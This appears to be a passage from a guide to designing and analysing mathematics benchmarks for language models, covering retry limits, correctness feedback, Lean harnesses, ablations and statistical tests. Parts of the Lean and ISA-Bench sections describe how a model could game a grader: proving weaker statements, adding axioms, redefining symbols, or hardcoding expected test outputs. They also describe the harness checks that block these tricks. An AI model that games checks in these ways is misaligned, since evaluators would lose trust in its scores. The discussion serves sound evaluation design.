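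The next step is to raise the limit until the scores flatten. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) did this for an agent that answers questions from a database, with limits from 10 to 50 tool calls. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 cut the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls from 62 to 3 out of 148 in one set, and from 118 to 11 out of 258 in another. Accuracy rose sharply over that range and then levelled off, so about 30 calls were enough. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, found that scores levelled off similarly between 10 and 15 calls. Few runs were still failing for lack of steps by then. This is better evidence that the limit is high enough than a flat score alone, because a score can also stop rising when runs hit some other limit, such as a timeout.

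McFadyen and colleagues define "flat" with a formula. If y(L) is the score at limit L, the growth rate is

g = (y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

and they treat a curve as flat when g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. That means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. This is very strict for a small test. Their FrontierMath experiment had 60 runs per model in each condition, so one extra success after the halfway point adds 1.7 points and makes the curve count as still rising.

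Limits on each program's time and memory should be chosen by a slightly different test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied the computing resources available in a coding benchmark. When the benchmark's recommended amounts were strictly enforced, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limit cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score. Removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points, although errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the model could use methods that needed more resources. Anthropic recommends a limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so high that it changes the score. An evaluator who wants to allow brute-force searches in mathematics might reasonably set it higher.

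Finally, the evaluator should record what the runs cost. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 131,072 output tokens for a direct attempt at a mathematics problem, but reports the tokens and dollars each model used, since many runs stop early. Cost can also justify setting a limit below the point where scores stop rising. MathArena caps its Lean proof benchmark at 200 tool calls to contain costs, and GPT-5.4 still cost nearly $10 per answer on the benchmark's first release.

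Suppose an evaluator pilots two models on 100 problems, with these illustrative results:

| Code rounds allowed | Model A: runs at the limit | Model A: score | Model B: runs at the limit | Model B: score | Model B: cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 48% | 85 | 20% | $0.10 |
| 10 | 15 | 57% | 60 | 36% | $0.18 |
| 20 | 4 | 61% | 30 | 51% | $0.30 |
| 40 | 1 | 62% | 8 | 61% | $0.42 |
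| 80 | 1 | 62% | 3 | 62% | $0.50 |

An evaluator who looked only at Model A would choose a limit of 20 rounds, which gives Model A a 10-point lead but leaves 30 of Model B's runs unfinished. If none of those runs has been counted as correct, Model B's score under a higher limit could be anywhere from 51% to 81%, so the lead is weak evidence that Model A is better.

Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 40 costs $12 more for Model B over the whole test and gains ten correct answers, or $1.20 per extra correct answer. Raising it from 40 to 80 costs another $8 and gains one. Forty rounds is a sensible limit for both models, and the evaluator should report the difference between them as too small to rank them. The evaluator should repeat the pilot for each new model, which may work in smaller steps than these two, as the open models did on Project Euler.

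## Feedback that reveals whether the answer is correct

A high retry limit does little harm if the model has to decide for itself when it has finished. But if the harness grades each answer and makes the model try again whenever the answer is wrong, each extra attempt tends to raise the score, even if the model ignores the feedback.

### Retrying wrong answers and retrying unreadable ones

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a problem on every attempt, the attempts are independent, and the harness allows up to k of them, stopping as soon as one is right. The model fails only if all k attempts fail, so its expected score is

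1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.3 and k = 3, the score is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%, more than double the 30% from a single attempt, although the model is no better at mathematics. It would get the same score if it wrote three answers without feedback and someone who knew the solution picked out a correct one whenever there was one.

A format reprompt can't have this effect, because a readable wrong answer ends the exchange. The table compares the two kinds of retry for a model whose responses are correct 30% of the time, readable but wrong 50%, and unreadable 20%.

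| Responses allowed | Retry only unreadable answers | Retry every answer that isn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 37.2% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 97.2% |

With format retries, the score levels off at 37.5%, the model's accuracy on its readable answers. With correctness feedback, it keeps rising towards 100%.

As with format retries, real gains are smaller because a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. If it solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, three attempts raise its score from 30% to only 46.8%. The gain also depends on how many answers are plausible. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that can only guess will always reach the correct answer within four attempts if it eliminates each rejected option. On a true-or-false question, a single "wrong"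 reveals the answer. If the answer is a 10×10 matrix, rejecting one attempt rules out almost none of the possibilities.

Correctness feedback can also change how models rank, because retries help a model more when its answers vary between attempts. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores 40% after one attempt and about 78% after three.

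### What MathConstruct's checker added

Balunović and colleagues measured how correctness feedback affected o3-mini, the strongest model in their main results. MathConstruct's checker returns a short explanation with every rejection, which the team normally used to review problems and analyse errors. In this experiment, o3-mini received these explanations in addition to the usual parser feedback, and its average accuracy rose from 60.54% to 66.94%.

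These explanations can be specific. On the cube-root problem, the checker rejected Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's list of pairs with the note that the cube root of 27,274,396 is not an integer. That number comes from the pair (5014, 5314), which the model had guessed by extending a pattern. Flash Thinking never saw the note, but a model that did could work out which pair to drop. On a third problem, about sequences that count their own entries, the checker identified the faulty sequence, the wrong entry and the correct count.

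With that much help, 6.4 points is a small gain. If o3-mini had retried each failure once without any explanation, and the retries had independently succeeded at the same 60.5% rate as before, its score would have risen from 60.5% to 84.4%. Most of its remaining failures were therefore probably on problems it couldn't solve, rather than on ones it could solve but got wrong by chance. Parser feedback added about 15 points, more than twice as much, but it came first and may have triggered some of the same second attempts.

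Balunović and colleagues ran the experiment to see how much a model could gain by writing its own checker and testing its constructions against it. The true checker gives an upper bound on that gain. They call assuming access to it "unrealistic" because models couldn't write correct checkers in early trials. The bound applies to one model from early 2025 and also depends on the problem, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did write a working test for the rook problem when it could run code.

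### Self-correction with and without the answer

Researchers had already met this problem in work on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) examined earlier papers that used the correct answer, or label, to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved under that rule, but when they revised without labels, their accuracy fell on every benchmark tested. The paper objected to using labels because someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

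A small calculation shows how the same revisions can raise one score and lower the other. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, a the chance that a revision spoils a right answer, and b the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Without labels, accuracy after one revision is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and revision makes a right answer wrong with probability a and a wrong answer right with probability b. If the harness uses labels to request revisions only of wrong answers, a has no effect and accuracy is p + (1 − p)b. With p = 0.8, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, revision raises the score from 80% to 84% with labels but lowers it to 76% without them, even though the model is equally good at revising in both cases. Without labels, revision helps only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa, which gets harder as the first answers improve.

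A reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), argued that models can correct themselves without labels if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, is zero. "Unbiased" presumably means that the prompt doesn't hint that the first answer was wrong. This was weak evidence for mathematics, since the experiments covered four models and six datasets, much of the analysis used a test of common-sense questions, and there were no error bars.

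Both papers predate the reasoning models that now lead mathematics benchmarks. Those models check and revise their work before giving a first answer, so their single-shot accuracy already includes some self-correction. How much an explicit review adds is still an open question, and *Beyond Benchmarks* has two experiments on it.

In one experiment, the MathArena team tested Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort on MathArena's hardest competition problems and on ArXivMath. They used several procedures that spend extra computation on each problem, none of which used the reference answers. Having the model check and revise its work improved results modestly, but the gains soon levelled off. Having it repeatedly combine several of its own solutions improved results more, and the gains continued for longer.

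The other experiment used BrokenArXiv, a benchmark that tests whether models resist false claims. The team takes a result from the abstract of a recent paper, changes it to contradict the original, and asks the model to prove it. A model gets full credit if it points out that the statement is false or admits it can't find a proof. It gets none if it "proves" the statement as given. In the self-correction test, models could critique and revise their attempt up to twice, but they weren't told whether it was wrong.

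| Model | One attempt | With self-correction | Gain in points | Average attempts used (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% | +21.0 | 2.64 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% | +20.7 | 2.86 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% | +0.4 | 3.00 |

Two of the three models improved a lot, so the 2023 finding that unaided revision lowers accuracy doesn't hold in general. But even Gemini failed on most of the problems. The team read the responses and found that models usually tried to repair the flawed proof instead of rejecting the statement. Consistent with this, GLM 5.1 used all three attempts on every problem and gained almost nothing.

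These models often can't tell that the statement is false, which is part of the difficulty. When asked only whether a statement was true or false, Gemini correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones. GLM 5.1 recognised 49.1% of the false ones and Step 3.5 Flash 41.1%. But Step gained far more from self-correction than GLM did, so the ability to recognise false statements doesn't explain the difference in their gains.

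A single word of feedback from the harness could also raise scores on BrokenArXiv, where a model fails by claiming to prove a false statement. If the harness responded "wrong" to the first attempt, the model could simply withdraw its claim and receive credit.

### What two code benchmarks send back

Two benchmarks from 2026 let models retry after a wrong result. Both return some messages that any programmer would see and others that depend on hidden answers.

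*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) asks models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or pressure vary over space and time. It has 645 problems and covers three software libraries: DOLFINx, Firedrake and deal.II. A program has to pass three stages:

- It runs and returns output in the right format.
- Its error, measured against a hidden reference solution, is at most ten times that of the benchmark's own baseline program (or one part in a million, if that is larger).
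- It takes at most three times as long as the baseline.

In the feedback experiment, GPT-5.4 had up to three attempts per problem. After each attempt, the harness returned error messages or the outcome of the stages, but never the reference solution.

*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 open models on 92 tasks from five programming games with tiny, unfamiliar instruction sets. In one game, SIC-1, the only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Models had five attempts. The harness returned the parser's error if the parser couldn't read the program, and the type of error if the program crashed. If the program ran but gave wrong output, the harness returned the expected and actual output of each test.

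| Benchmark | Model | Attempts | First attempt | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDEAgent-Bench, DOLFINx | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| PDEAgent-Bench, Firedrake | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| PDEAgent-Bench, deal.II | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| ISA-Bench | Gemma-4 31B | 5 | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| ISA-Bench | Phi-4-Reasoning | 5 | 1.1% | 26.1% |
| ISA-Bench | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5 | 10.9% | 14.1% |
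| ISA-Bench | All 14 models | 5 | 9.9% | 20.8% |

On PDEAgent-Bench, much of the gain seems to come from ordinary debugging. More programs ran successfully after feedback, and *PDEAgent-Bench* attributes many of the first failures to compilation errors, output formats and misused library functions. Failures that required a different numerical method were harder to fix. Three independent attempts would have raised the success rate from 46.0% to 84.3%. The actual rate was 59.8%, which again suggests that the model kept failing on the same problems.

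Telling a model that it failed the accuracy stage is still correctness feedback, because the harness needs the reference solution to judge accuracy. An engineer solving a new equation would see the compiler errors and the running time, but not the true error. The engineer could estimate that error by solving the equation again on a finer grid and seeing how much the result changed. The benchmark also relies on finer grids for the 109 problems that have no exact solution. A model that can run code could make the same check, so an evaluator could withhold the accuracy verdict and still give the model a fair chance to find its errors.

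Comparing scores with retries to single-attempt scores would also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the single-attempt ranking on DOLFINx with 54.1%. GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 59.8%, but it was allowed retries.

ISA-Bench reveals more, because it returns the expected outputs of the same tests that decide the score. In one SIC-1 task, the model must write a program that negates its input, and the only test uses the input 3. If the program runs but gives the wrong output, the model is shown the expected output, −3, and could then write a program that prints −3 whatever the input. Pola and colleagues don't report any model doing this, but returning results from one set of tests and scoring on another would easily rule it out.

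Most early messages on ISA-Bench were about syntax. The parser rejected 89% of first attempts on SIC-1 and 72% on Human Resource Machine, a game about moving items between conveyor belts. Phi-4-Reasoning rose from last place on first attempts to joint third after five, mainly because it went from solving 0 tasks on Human Resource Machine to solving 20. Some of that gain is probably closer to formatting repair than to new reasoning. Pola and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their counts how much came from fixing syntax, changing strategy or having more tries.

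The main results probably overstate Gemma's gain. Its final score includes 13 of the 31 SIC-1 tasks, but in three further runs the model solved an average of only 2.7. The averages from those runs add up to about 22 tasks on the first attempt and 45 after five, compared with 23 and 56 in the main results, so Gemma's score still doubles.

### Lean, where the checker is also a working tool

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its compiler reports errors in a proof and decides whether the proof is valid. People who write Lean rely on these messages constantly, so a test that withheld them would measure an unusual skill. The messages also reveal much less than a verdict on a short answer would. They can show which step failed and what remains to be proved, but the model still has to find the missing argument, and it can't do that by eliminating a few options.

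ArXivLean, MathArena's benchmark of formal proofs, takes this approach a long way. It has 41 theorems from the abstracts of recent papers. The model gets each theorem in ordinary language and in Lean, and has to return a complete Lean file with a proof. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, it can use these tools, up to a limit of 200 calls:

- a Lean compiler, which returns errors and warnings
- an exact search and a search by meaning over existing Lean definitions and theorems
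- a file that stores lemmas the model has already proved and adds them to later runs
- a submission check, which applies the same tests as the grader

Before submitting a proof, a model can use the submission check to find out whether it will be accepted. On a benchmark with numerical answers, the same tool would let the model try numbers until it found the right one.

Access to the grader creates a different risk, because a model can search for loopholes as well as proofs. It might prove a weaker theorem than the one it was given, so the harness pastes the original statement over the model's version before checking. It might add the result it needs as an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, so the harness rejects any axiom beyond the standard ones. More subtly, it might keep the statement's text but change what the symbols mean. For example, if a file redefines "less than"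 so that it holds between any two numbers, many false inequalities become easy to prove. The harness uses a program called Comparator to catch such changes.

Even with this help, the best models proved few of the theorems in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both scored 17.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.6%, and Step 3.5 Flash scored zero. The gap between the GPT models and Gemini is equivalent to one theorem out of 41, which is too small to rank them by.

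*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a similar protocol on 200 problems from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams. Models had 40 turns, in which they could run Lean code, search the library and submit a final proof. The harness rejected proofs that introduced axioms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 13 models with 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%. These scores aren't comparable with ArXivLean's, because Ravi and colleagues chose problems that Lean's existing mathematical library could support, whereas a theorem in ArXivLean can require thousands of lines of new code.

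Neither benchmark reports a run without the compiler's messages, so we can't tell how much they contribute to these scores. The closest evidence is a comparison between models by Ravi and colleagues, who found that models which ran more Lean code tended to score higher, while weaker attempts often got stuck searching for theorems that don't exist. The correlation was modest. GPT-5 reached 17% with very few runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and scored 4%. A stronger model may also make better use of the compiler, so the pattern doesn't establish that more feedback would help a given model.

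Scores from either benchmark therefore measure how well a model proves theorems with access to a compiler. An evaluator shouldn't compare them with results for a prover that wrote each proof in a single attempt.

### Two questions to ask about any message

An evaluator who is unsure about a message can first check whether the harness could have produced it without the reference answer, the same test used for format reprompts. If the message gives feedback on correctness, the evaluator should also check whether someone using the model on a new problem would have the same information.

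| Message | Possible without the reference answer? | Available to a user with a new problem? |
|---|---|---|
| "No boxed answer found" | Yes | Yes |
| A Python error trace | Yes | Yes, by running the code |
| A Lean compiler error | Yes | Yes |
| "The rank is 10, which is greater than 3" | Yes, from the conditions in the problem | Only with a working checker |
| "The accuracy stage failed" | No | No, but a finer grid gives an estimate |
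| "Expected −3, got 3" | No | Sometimes, for a few known examples |
| "Wrong, try again" | No | No |

If both answers are yes, the message can be part of the main protocol, as long as every model gets it. If both are no, the evaluator should keep it out of the main score.

The rank message shows why use of the reference answer can't be the only criterion for deciding whether feedback is acceptable. MathConstruct's checker needs no stored solution because the problem itself states the conditions the matrix has to satisfy. But somebody still has to turn those conditions into a correct program, and the early models couldn't do that on this benchmark. Sending the message is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to represent searches where users supply their own checker, as a mathematician looking for a counterexample might. In a test of unaided problem solving, the harness should withhold the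 message, or the evaluator should report the result separately.

Feedback can include expected outputs from examples in the task description, since the model could have read them there anyway, but not expected outputs from the graded tests, which are part of the answer key.

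## Measuring how much the protocol changed the score

An ablation is an experiment that switches one part of a system on or off to see how much the result depends on it. In a mathematics test, the evaluator gives the same model the same problems under two protocols that differ in one element, such as reprompting after a formatting error, and compares the scores. Repaired formatting, extra attempts and chance can all contribute to the difference in scores, and a well-designed ablation separates their effects.

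### Switching one element at a time

Both protocols should use the same model version, prompt, sampling settings, token limits and hosting service. If the evaluator needs two runs, it's best to interleave their requests over the same period, because a hosted model can change from one week to the next.

Some elements don't need a second run.

| Element | Can saved responses supply the comparison? |
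|---|---|
| Parser | Yes, by rescoring them |
| Format reprompts | Yes, by scoring only the first responses |
| A lower limit on code rounds | Yes, if the prompt never stated the limit |
| Code on or off | No, because the model works differently from the start |
| Thinking on or off | No |

The evaluator can compute single-shot accuracy from a run with reprompts if the harness saves every response, the answer the parser extracted from it, and whether the response ended by itself or hit a limit. The single-shot score and the score with reprompts then use the same first responses, so random variation in those responses can't create a difference between the scores. If the first prompt mentions retries, however, the model may answer differently, and the evaluator needs a separate run without that sentence to measure single-shot accuracy.

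Switching elements one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case outside mathematics in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Their benchmark asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Originally, the harness handled retries and removed duplicates, and the scorer checked the form of the submission rather than whether the records were correct. Replacing only the scorer left all seven models tied, because the harness still did both tasks for them. Their scores differed only when the scorer was replaced and the models had to handle retries and duplicates themselves.

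An evaluator who suspects that two elements of a protocol interact can run the evaluation with both, with each one alone, and with neither. The effects of two elements often overlap. In Huang and Liu's work, adding drafts raised the score by 24.75 points without candidate answers but by only 13.13 points with them.

### Readable answers and correct answers

If unparseable answers count as wrong, accuracy is the product of two shares:

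accuracy = share of answers that are readable × accuracy among the readable answers.

In a hypothetical test of 200 problems, the parser can read 160 of the first responses, and 112 of those are right. The readable share is 80%, the accuracy among readable responses is 70%, and the overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

The two factors help diagnose a low score, but they can mislead an evaluator who is comparing protocols. Suppose the harness reprompts the other 40 problems, all 40 answers become readable, and 18 are right. Overall accuracy rises to 130 out of 200, or 65%. No answer got worse, but accuracy among readable answers falls from 70% to 65% because only 45% of the newly readable answers are right. To avoid this, the evaluator has to compare the protocols problem by problem.

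### Splitting a gain

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) split the change in a score into three parts, which they call margins. They studied models that revise their own answers without being told whether those answers are correct, but the method works for any two protocols.

| Old protocol | New protocol | Contribution to the change | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Answers that became right, minus those that became wrong | Content margin |
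| Unreadable | Readable | Right answers under the new protocol | Format-recovery margin |
| Readable | Unreadable | Minus the right answers under the old protocol | Format-loss margin |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | Zero | None |

Dividing each count by the total number of problems gives three figures that add up exactly to the change in accuracy. The next table shows some of the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Figures are in percentage points, and rounding explains the small discrepancies.

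| Model | Test | Total change | Content | Recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MATH | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | MATH | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

Almost all of Qwen3.5-9B's gain of about 10 points on MATH came from problems where the first response had no readable answer and the revision did, so the total overstates how many wrong answers the model corrected. Format effects can also make revision look harmful. Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K with an earlier set of prompts that left many revisions cut off before the answer, and format effects accounted for 6.5 of those points. With repaired prompts and larger token limits, it gained 1.0 point.

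Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much larger model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, which gained 15.5 points on MATH with a content margin of zero. That result is less certain, because 38% of the model's first answers were unreadable, so the content margin covers only 60% of the problems.

Scoring errors affect the content margin less than they affect the scores. When the researchers regraded Qwen3.5-9B's readable MATH answers with computer algebra, 86 of 313 changed from wrong to right, but the content margin stayed at zero because the original scorer's errors were the same before and after revision and cancelled out.

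The method doesn't separate formatting from reasoning as cleanly as the margins' names suggest. A recovered answer may contain new mathematics as well as new formatting. The set of problems with readable answers under both protocols also depends partly on the new protocol's effects, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the content margin isn't a pure measure of better reasoning.

One check estimated how many of the recovered answers the models already had. It added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable first responses and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. For Qwen3.5-9B on MATH, the published percentages imply that this produced 34 right answers on the 87 problems with unreadable responses, compared with 41 after the full revision. The model could therefore have made most of the ten-point gain without reviewing its reasoning.

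In another check, they kept the reasoning fixed and forced the model to end with an answer in a permitted form, such as digits only. On tests where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content margin. Their text counts eight such cases, but their table lists six. All six were multiple-choice tests, so this is weak evidence about mathematics. The method can't easily handle MATH, where answers include fractions and roots.

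### Separating the repair from another attempt

The split is less informative for format reprompts. The harness sends a reprompt only after an unreadable answer, so the content and loss margins are zero by design and the whole gain counts as recovery. The evaluator needs another comparison to tell whether the model restated its earlier answer or solved the problem on the second try.

One way to measure the protocol's effect on the score is to have the model try the same problems again without seeing its first response. In the 200-problem example, suppose the model correctly solves 12 of the 40 problems whose first answers were unreadable.

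| What happens to the 40 unreadable problems | Extra right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 56% |
| A fresh attempt, without the first response | 12 | 62% |
| A format reprompt, with the first response | 18 | 65% |

The reprompt adds 9 points, but 6 of them could come from another attempt alone. The other 3 come from letting the model see its first response.

The fresh attempt should have the same token limit as the reprompt. If the reprompt allows 100 tokens and the fresh attempt allows 16,000, the model could solve many problems in the fresh attempt that it had no room to solve in the reprompt, and the comparison would exaggerate the role of new work.

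Even a fair comparison shows only which gains another attempt could explain. Some of the 12 problems may be easy ones where the first response already contained the right answer, in which case the reprompt would have recovered it without any new mathematics. Because there are only 18 gains, the evaluator can read the first response for each and count how many state the right answer.

### A gain that replicated for the wrong reasons

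*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an evaluation in which several of these problems occurred together. The questions were about ageing biology rather than mathematics. An automated search looked for a better harness for Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, a small model tuned on that subject. The starting harness gave the model 64 tokens in total for its thinking and answer. The search found an apparent fix, which was to call the model again with thinking switched off if the first call used nearly all its tokens. The improvement held up on a second set of questions.

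Later audits found three problems:

- The starting harness had almost no chance of producing a readable answer. In a corrected test on 556 new questions, it produced none. The rescue had made answers visible, which doesn't show that it improved them.
- The search had never tried simply switching thinking off. In the corrected test, that setting was 1.2 points more accurate than the rescue, with a 95% interval from 2.8 points worse to 5.2 points better, at 47% of the token cost.
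- In the original runs, the harness had sent the model the reference answer to each question as if it were an earlier reply.

Repeating the test on a second set of questions couldn't reveal the leaked answers, because those questions went through the same faulty software. The auditors found the leak by comparing the number of prompt tokens the server counted with the number in the request they thought they were sending. The difference matched the length of the reference answer. An evaluator can do the same check in a few minutes, or print one complete request and read it.

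Xu and Chen then ran four larger studies with rules fixed in advance. The results from those that used GSM8K show why the lesson isn't simply to turn thinking off. These studies compared thinking within a limit of 512 tokens with no thinking within a limit of 1,500. For SmolLM3-3B, newly readable answers added 19.7 points, problems with readable answers both ways subtracted 3.6, and newly unreadable answers subtracted 5.3, for a net gain of 10.8. The newly readable answers equaled 182% of the net gain, so the three parts are clearer in points than as shares.

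Turning off thinking raised Intern-S1-mini's number of readable answers on the 527 problems from 253 to 526 but lowered its accuracy by 28.7 points. The model gained 5.6 points from newly readable answers and lost 34.3 points on problems it had answered readably with thinking. An evaluator who tracked only the share of readable answers would have chosen the much less accurate setting. The rescue kept the thinking and made a second call only when the model ran out of tokens. On GSM8K, it scored higher than the no-thinking setting by 8.9 points for SmolLM3-3B and by about 34 points for both Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-14B.

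Their second study also shows why a trivial baseline is useful. On the biology questions, two harnesses found by search raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 34 points, to 54.0% and 54.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. Few mathematics benchmarks have an answer that common, but scores on one with many true-or-false or "no solution" problems need to be compared with the same baseline.

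### Testing a difference on the same problems

Two protocols tested on the same problems give the same result on most of them. McNemar's test ignores these problems because they don't show which protocol is better. It uses only b, the number of problems solved only under the first protocol, and c, the number solved only under the second. If the protocols were equally good, each of these b + c problems would be equally likely to favour either one. Under that assumption, the exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

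In the 200-problem example, the reprompt gets 18 of the 40 right and the fresh attempt gets 12, but those totals don't determine the result of the test.

| Overlap | Only the reprompt right | Only the fresh attempt right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 are among the 18 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 of the 12 are among the 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The first case provides some evidence that seeing the first response helps, but in the second, the same difference of 6 could easily be luck. The evaluator needs the results for each problem to tell the two cases apart.

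A common approximation, given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which the evaluator compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 10 against 4 it gives 1.79 and the same p-value of 0.18. The exact test is safer when b + c is small.

McNemar's test isn't suitable for comparing a reprompted score with the single-shot score from the same run. The reprompt can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so c is always zero and the coin-toss assumption is false. An interval for the size of the gain is more useful. Here, 18 gains in 200 problems is 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±4 points.

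An evaluator who compares many protocols or models should also correct for the number of tests. With Holm's method, which Huang and Liu used, the smallest of m p-values must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

### Intervals over problems and runs

Two sources of chance affect a measured gain. The evaluator could have picked other problems, and the model could have given other answers to the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. For the difference between two protocols on n problems with k runs of each, the standard error is

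√((σ_P² + σ_R²/k) / n),

where σ_P measures how much the true effect varies between problems and σ_R how much the measured effect varies between runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

With 200 problems, data noise σ_P = 0.2 and prediction noise σ_R = 0.5, one run per protocol gives a 95% interval of ±7.5 points. Four runs per protocol narrow it to ±4.4, but more runs alone cannot narrow it below ±2.8. These values are illustrative, but Wang found across many evaluations that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated runs are often worth the extra compute.

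Repeated runs of one problem aren't independent evidence about different problems. To calculate a 95% interval for the gain, the evaluator can average the runs for each problem, draw a new set of problems at random with replacement, recalculate the gain, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated gains. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, for the same reason. It cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct intervals about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

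The MathArena team checked its confidence intervals by simulation. It runs each model four times per problem, pools all the solutions, and reports p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of solutions. Because repeating the real evaluation hundreds of times would have cost too much, the team used a statistical model to estimate each language model's chance of solving each problem, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. It then simulated 1,000 new evaluations from those chances and counted how often the interval contained the true average.

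The pooled formula did so 95.99% of the time, close to the intended 95%. A more elaborate method, which estimated the noise separately for each problem from its four runs, reached only 87.75%, likely because four runs are too few for such an estimate. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem solves it in all four runs about two thirds of the time, and the method then estimates that problem's noise as zero.

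The simulation kept the problems fixed, so the interval shows how much the score might change if the team reran the same test. It is too narrow for a claim about other problems of the same kind. For example, GPT-5.5's interval on ArXivMath is about ±4 points. If the model got each question either always right or always wrong, four runs would give no more information than one, and the interval for new questions would be about ±8.5 points.

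A simple way to check the whole analysis is to run the old protocol twice and compare the two runs as if they were different protocols. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. If such comparisons often show a significant difference, the analysis's intervals are too narrow. Some variation is normal even with randomness switched off. When Xu and Chen reran one model on a different graphics card, more than half of its responses changed, though no accuracy figure moved by more than one point.

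### Matching the cost

A protocol that uses more tokens should beat a cheaper one, so the evaluator should also compare it with another way of spending the same amount. Suppose code rounds cost four times as much as a single attempt, with these illustrative results:

| Run | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no code | 50% | $0.10 |
| Four attempts, no code, most common answer | 58% | $0.40 |
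| One attempt with code rounds | 62% | $0.40 |

Code raises the score by 12 points over a single attempt without it, but by only 4 over a model without code that has the same budget. A user who turns code on gains the 12 points, while the 4-point difference is closer to the benefit of running code rather than doing more work.

The control must not use the reference answers. Scoring the most common of four answers is fair, but counting the problem as solved if any of the four is right would amount to correctness feedback. Voting doesn't work for tasks like the 10×10 matrix, where two valid answers rarely match. For those tasks, the evaluator can instead raise the token limit or let the model choose among its own attempts.

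This control can remove most of an apparent gain. Xu and Chen cite work by Oved and colleagues (2026) on programs that evolve solutions over many rounds. These programs lost most of their advantage over independent attempts once both had the same number of tokens and the researchers had closed loopholes in the scoring.

Comparing methods at a single token budget can also favour one by accident, so when the MathArena team compared multi-step procedures on Gemini 3 Flash, it tried each one over a similar range of token use. One procedure, designed for DeepSeekMath-V2, did poorly, and the team suspects that it doesn't suit Gemini. A protocol tuned on one model may therefore show little or no benefit on another.

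### Checking whether the ranking changed

Parsers, reprompts and limits can each help one model more than another, so an ablation on a single model can't show whether the ranking changed. The evaluator should repeat the ablation on every model in the ranking, or at least on those with similar scores. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching among the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points and changed the order of the models.

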